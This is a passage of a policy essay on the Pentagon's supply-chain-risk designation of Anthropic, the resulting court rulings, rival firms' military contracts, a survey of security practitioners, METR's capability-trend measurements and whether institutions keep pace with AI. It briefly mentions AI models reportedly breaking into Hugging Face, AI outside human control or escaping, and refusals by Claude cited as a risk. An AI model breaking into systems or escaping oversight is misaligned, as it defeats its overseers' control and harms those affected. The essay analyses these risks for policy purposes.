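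Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The government's lawyers admitted that no statute authorized Hegseth's wider ban on commercial activity. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump's order had exceeded his constitutional powers.

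### The appeals ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in the military's supply of AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The decision depended on the meaning of "any person" and "manipulate". Katsas took "manipulate" in a neutral dictionary sense, roughly to arrange or control something skilfully. In this sense, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, which can deny the Pentagon a function. The judges did not doubt the company's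 "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

By the same reasoning, it did not matter that Anthropic has no kill switch. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need later versions of Claude, each of which Anthropic shapes through training. The majority added that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. In California, government lawyers repeatedly cited one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

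The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. It considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because the company later made its case to Hegseth, who rejected it in June.

Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at oral argument in May, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, arguing that a law that also lists sabotage and malicious functions covers people who subvert a product by deception, not a contractor that openly enforces the agreed terms. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labeled a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that Congress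 wrote the law to address other dangers.

The majority has a good point about future models. Testers can miss behaviour they did not think to look for, so a clean result on one version does not guarantee the next. But its reading of the law is far too broad. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly any of them could count as a supply-chain risk, and a defence secretary could choose which to punish. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, expects the ruling to create uncertainty for contractors generally (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

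The two rulings are compatible as interpretations of two different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Their factual findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a main reason for the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was not the reason at all.

Anthropic cited that conflict on 13 October when it asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the request because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s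 Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly just agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok models on classified systems.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but the contract language it published also bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause restricts very little by itself, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters and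 limited the models to cloud servers, which makes them harder to run on board a drone. It later added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business, and the charge is only partly fair, because a filter that OpenAI operates may stop a forbidden use that Anthropic, relying only on a contractual promise, would never have known about.

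Google reportedly reached a similar agreement in April for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the company's AI is not intended for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful decisions.

The companies' public statements are therefore more alike than their terms. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have applied even if the law and the Pentagon's policy allowed the use. OpenAI's limit depends on what the law and that policy require. Under the reported terms, Google cannot enforce its wording. Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their companies' approach enough to file a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic.

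### The agencies that kept working with Anthropic

In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, and Amodei went to the White House to discuss possible collaboration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying Mythos.

NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude after Trump's order, but Lin's temporary ruling had since lifted that order. The NSA's use of Mythos is stranger because the agency belongs to the Pentagon, where the other designation still applied. The Pentagon's fears could still have been sincere, since an agency might reasonably use a model to look for software flaws while refusing to rely on it in combat. But the government gave Lin no evidence to explain the difference, and she took the continued cooperation as a sign that officials did not really regard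 Anthropic as a saboteur.

The rest of the Pentagon was moving away from Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that, according to the Pentagon's technology chief in September, 90 percent of its classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the remaining work would soon be moved too.

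### Who should decide

The Pentagon holds that an elected government should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither voters nor Congress chose Amodei. A company also knows little about the operation in which its product will be used. If every supplier set its own rules, a commander might have to check a dozen companies' policies before using one system. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the maker of critical software reserves control over lawful uses.

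Anthropic's principle is that a company may refuse to supply its product for uses it considers wrong or for which it considers the product unreliable. For weapons, the reliability argument is stronger than the moral one, because the developer often knows more than its customer about how a model fails. The Pentagon's own directive requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, and testers need to know if a supplier thinks its model is not ready. The moral argument is more open to the Pentagon's objection, since a company's values could just as easily lead it to obstruct a use that most citizens support.

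A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses is largely agreeing to whatever the current administration's lawyers approve. The executive branch interprets much of the relevant law itself, often in secret, and writes the policy on autonomous weapons.

The two principles conflict less than the dispute suggests, because the government can insist on unrestricted use, the company can refuse, and the government can then buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could have done this, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The Pentagon moved to other suppliers quickly, which suggests that this would have worked. Switching would not have addressed the use of Claude in contractors' products, but the Pentagon could have written a narrower rule for those.

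With the designation, the Pentagon treated Anthropic's refusal to support weapons that choose their own targets as a danger in itself, which it would not have done by only cancelling the contract. In Geneva, most states treat such weapons as the danger and human control as the remedy. The designation also fits securitization theory unusually well, because Hegseth said that American lives were at stake and used that claim to justify skipping the normal procedure. One court rejected the claim and the other largely deferred to it.

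While the appeals ruling stands, a developer that doubts its model can choose targets safely has a reason to leave that doubt out of its contracts. It could still tell the Pentagon's testers privately, but they would be free to ignore the warning.

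## Whether security institutions keep up with the pace of AI

The Pentagon issued a formal designation eight days after its ultimatum to Anthropic, and the courts took about six months to rule on it. In the meantime, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and then a successor. Security institutions can evidently act quickly on some things, but many people who have worked in them think they are too slow for AI overall.

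### What practitioners expect

The best evidence of their views is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, gathered between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and intelligence leaders.

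The respondents' median forecast for AGI was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents thought AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence. They agreed much less about the risks than about the timing.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median of 33 percent; the middle half ranged from 15 to 75 percent |
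| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent; most said less |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority said below 1 percent |
| Highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35 percent said below 1 percent, 26 percent said 5 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to say |

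Many respondents evidently thought that a loss of control would not usually kill millions of people. The question's wording allows this, because AI "outside human control" could mean anything from one program using a stolen password to the scenario Bengio fears. This range of meanings may also explain why the answers clustered towards both ends of the scale. Someone who took the question literally could have answered 100 percent after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the survey had closed six days before that disclosure.

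IST gives most prominence to a comparison between the risk people expected and the risk they would accept, reporting that 61 percent put the chance of catastrophe at or above their own limit. But only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, so this is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample. Of the 56, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16 percent put it in the same range. IST therefore overstates this result when it says that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their threshold. It is still remarkable that about 25 people with this sort of background think AI is more dangerous than society should tolerate.

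The respondents' ranking of threats resembles the one in the official documents. Seventy-two percent put misuse by adversaries among their top three, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually handing over decisions to AI were each chosen by 39 percent. The leading concern about military uses of AI was that it would speed up operations beyond commanders' ability to control them.

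When IST asked respondents about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response, 48 percent chose laws and regulations, and 38 percent chose coordination between government and companies. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Respondents also said the government had no procedure for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control. They were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI.

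These answers do not represent the whole security establishment. IST recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for completing the survey. People who already cared about AI were more likely to accept, and 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The complaint that the security community underestimates AI therefore comes from AI specialists. They may well be right, since they are in a good position to judge, but budget officials and colonels might have listed different worries.

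The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. It had called for a pause in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, so it benefits if security officials seem alarmed. IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis. The results do not especially help the funder, since respondents who favoured safety over speed outnumbered those who favoured the reverse by only 32 to 29 percent. The funding is a better reason to be careful with IST's summary than to reject the survey's numbers.

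### Comparing the clocks

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, the evaluator that the British institute asked to review its July incident. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours or can be trusted with a 27-hour job.

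Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues for t months, the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(t/3.6).

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, which multiplies it by about 10. The table applies the formula to some government procedures. The last column uses the slower doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) gives for its original data from 2019 to 2025.

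| Procedure | Time | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access to a new model under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| A 90-day review | 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Yearly review of Directive 3000.09 | 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Vetting Anthropic for a Top Secret clearance | 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |
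| The Geneva experts' mandate for 2027 and 2028 | 24 months | 100 times | 11 times |

At the faster rate, by the end of a 90-day review, models could handle tasks nearly twice as long as at the start. Over the two-year mandate, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. At the slower rate, it would grow to about 290 hours, less than two months of full-time work. Small differences in the doubling time therefore matter much more to diplomats working over two years than to a testing team working over 90 days.

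### Why the trend may mislead

METR's time horizon measures skill at software tasks, not danger. A model that can complete a software task that takes a programmer 27 hours may be no better than its predecessor at helping someone grow a virus. A model with twice the horizon also does not do twice the damage, because damage depends on who can use the model, what its filters block and how well potential victims have protected themselves. The horizon is most relevant to cyberattacks and AI research, because both consist largely of software work.

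The success rate a model needs also depends on how it is used. A hacker who can try again may accept a model that fails half the time, but a crew relying on one to identify incoming missiles would not.

AI progress is less impressive on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI similarly found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Intelligence analysts and military commanders rarely get answers that a computer can check.

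Data from inside AI companies is less dramatic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to assume that test scores carry over to ordinary work. However, the forecasts were partly extrapolated from another index of AI ability, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, whose models might do better.

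The measurements are uncertain too. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, at least for this kind of task.

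The same proportional increase in task length does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, and some of the earlier growth may have been easier to achieve than it looked. Frontier models have since passed that range, so the finding gives little reason to expect a slowdown now.

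Progress could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Officials who want to know how fast AI is advancing may therefore depend on what a company agrees to show them.

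The formula can't be extended very far. Over ten years, it would turn a 27-hour task into one that would take a person more than 30 million years. The trend will change well before then, but defence planners still have to buy weapons that will be in service for much longer than ten years.

### Weapons that outlast their assumptions

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that defence planning relies on a country's weapons development keeping pace with the science available to its enemies. The paper comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs.

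The US Navy's new Columbia-class submarine shows how slow weapons development can be. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, a year before the IST survey's median date for AGI. The boats are meant to serve until late in the century. If AI helped an enemy find such submarines, the navy could not redesign them in time. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

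The paper illustrates how far AI can upset a forecast with a hypothetical analyst who extrapolates from earlier progress. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, predictions would have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s, but AlphaFold achieved it within a few years. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until about 2045.

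These cases are among AI's greatest successes, so they are weak evidence about the average field. Building a weapon also takes much more than predicting a protein's shape.

The paper's argument about costs is more general. Suppose six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, take a year to produce one promising idea for breaking a code, at a total cost of $1.44 million in salaries. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. These candidates could be far worse than the mathematicians' idea and still be worth trying. This approach works only if answers are cheap to check, as they are for some problems in cryptography and the design of explosive charges. It would work much less well for a new war plan.

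Generous and colleagues also point out that defence doctrine assumes human adversaries, whether states or terrorists, a problem that faster procurement would not fix. A powerful AI system outside human control might have unfamiliar motives and be impossible to deter. They want the government to run a large programme to discover what threats AI can create, and to work more closely with AI companies. They also recommend changes to the national laboratories, including their own, so they have an institutional interest in what they propose. Their case for strengthening existing defences and adding new ones does not depend on that interest. They acknowledge that constantly developing new ways to strike back could start an arms race.

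### Where the time goes

Secrecy delays work because a company's engineers need clearances before they can help with a classified problem. Clearances for Anthropic's engineers took 18 months. Respondents to the IST survey also complained that the military keeps its data in separate, incompatible systems, partly because of classification. Secrecy has good uses, but it can also leave two offices working on the same problem for months without knowing it.

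A shortage of expert staff slows everything else. Respondents described senior officials with little technical knowledge and a government with "no independent capacity for evaluation". Such an agency has to rely on vendors' claims or wait for the few people who can check them. Hiring more experts would help, but agencies have to compete with AI companies for them.

In about a quarter of the answers about what holds back military AI, respondents blamed slow, outdated procurement. Generous and colleagues found that the government was largely unable to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs because it lacked suitable computers and flexible procurement. But the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work off Anthropic within about seven months, which suggests that some of the usual delay comes from priorities as well as rules.

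The defence act of December 2025 gave the Pentagon until January 2028 to apply a standard assessment to all its major AI systems. At the current rate measured by METR, AI time horizons would grow more than a hundredfold in those 25 months. An assessment method designed at the start of that period might miss abilities that models gained later.

Congress deals with much of military AI through the annual defence act, so a proposal that misses one act may wait a year for the next. Senator Rounds proposed the committee on AGI in July 2025, and its report is due in January 2027. Those 18 months are enough time for a 32-fold increase on METR's scale, and any law based on the committee's advice would come later.

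More money and staff could shorten all of these delays, but they would do little for the Geneva talks, which are held up mainly by the consensus rule rather than a lack of meetings.

### Whose pace matters?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the assumption that society will change as fast as AI's abilities do. They consider advanced AI transformative, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology.

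If they are right, a hundredfold increase in METR's horizon would increase threats by far less than a hundredfold. China's armed forces also have to test new equipment, train people to use it and persuade commanders to trust it. An American programme that moves more slowly than AI research may therefore still be fast enough to keep up with its Chinese equivalent. This weakens the argument from Los Alamos, because a laboratory discovery endangers a submarine only after an enemy has turned it into equipment that works at sea.

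The argument is less reassuring about adversaries with few procedures to follow. A criminal group can use a new hacking tool the day it appears, while a hospital may need weeks to install the fix. Of the 42 people who answered the IST survey's questions on cybersecurity, 57 percent expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, although most also expected it to improve defence greatly. Respondents were more divided on biological weapons. Some found AI's ability to design pathogens alarming in itself, while others said growing, storing and spreading them was still the hard part.

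Slow adoption is an even weaker safeguard against loss of control. An AI company can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside the company has tested it and before any army or ministry has adopted it. Organisations slow AI's effects on the world partly because people decide when to use it, and that limit would fail if a system acted without their permission.

Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For security, resilience might mean hospitals that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, or laboratories that can detect a new disease early. Such measures suit slow institutions because they are useful whether the next attack comes from a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system, and whether or not METR's trend continues.

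### When delay protects people

Some IST respondents wanted the armed forces to take more risks. One criticized "a culture that confuses caution with control". Others saw this caution as protective, and one of them warned that removing oversight by military lawyers and inspectors general could be "deeply catastrophic".

The case for going slowly is clearest for nuclear weapons. Half of the 42 people who answered the survey's nuclear questions thought the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits. Respondents wanted to start with low-risk functions and test thoroughly. They most feared an accident in which a false warning or a misreading by AI hurries leaders into a decision. A faster system would give leaders even less time to discover the mistake.

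A slow process protects people only if it restricts what can be done in the meantime. Under Directive 3000.09, the army cannot normally field a launcher-hunting drone until it has passed both senior reviews, so a slow review keeps an untested weapon out of use. States may build and use such drones while diplomats discuss them in Geneva, so slow talks leave the weapons unregulated. Someone who wants more restraint therefore has reason to want faster talks but to be wary of shortening the reviews. The waiting period that Amodei proposed for much stronger models would work like the weapons review.

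However, delay protects people only if somebody uses the time to look for faults, and the planned cut to the Pentagon's operational testing office could leave weapons waiting without better tests. Delay can also lead to deaths, for instance if troops under drone attack go without a defence that already works. The directive therefore allows a waiver for urgent military need, but the reviews would no longer protect anyone if commanders used it routinely.

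### What moves quickly and what does not

Governments have been quickest to plan spending, reorganise and strengthen cyber defences. For example, the budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is very large, Hegseth wants a new command ready a year after he announced it, and the June order gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their networks.

One minister or president can order, or at least start, most of these measures. They create jobs, contracts and larger budgets, so somebody inside the system wants them to succeed. They also work without a rival's consent. Fixing a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, makes the hospital safer even if China does nothing.

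Binding limits on a state's own weapons or AI projects take an option away from the armed forces and give nobody a larger budget, and their benefit may depend on whether rivals accept the same limits and keep to them. Governments can impose limits quickly when somebody else bears the burden, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls on Anthropic's models in June. The US government has not moved as quickly to limit what its own armed forces may do.

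The apparent lack of a plan for a loss of control is harder to explain, because a plan would need no treaty, no rival's consent and very little money. RAND's researchers asked for one in February 2025, but the Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly that it has written one. The most likely reason is that nobody is responsible for writing it, and no contractor earns much from a plan that may never be used. The disagreement about warning signs is a reason to write the plan sooner, since officials may get no notice.

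The plan would have to specify who can order a data centre to shut down, whom a company should call if its model escapes at night, and how the US government would tell the Chinese government that an attack was an accident. Some of those questions involve legal powers that only Congress can grant. But a small group of officials could probably write a useful first version in 90 days, the time the White House gave the Pentagon to rewrite its weapons directive.
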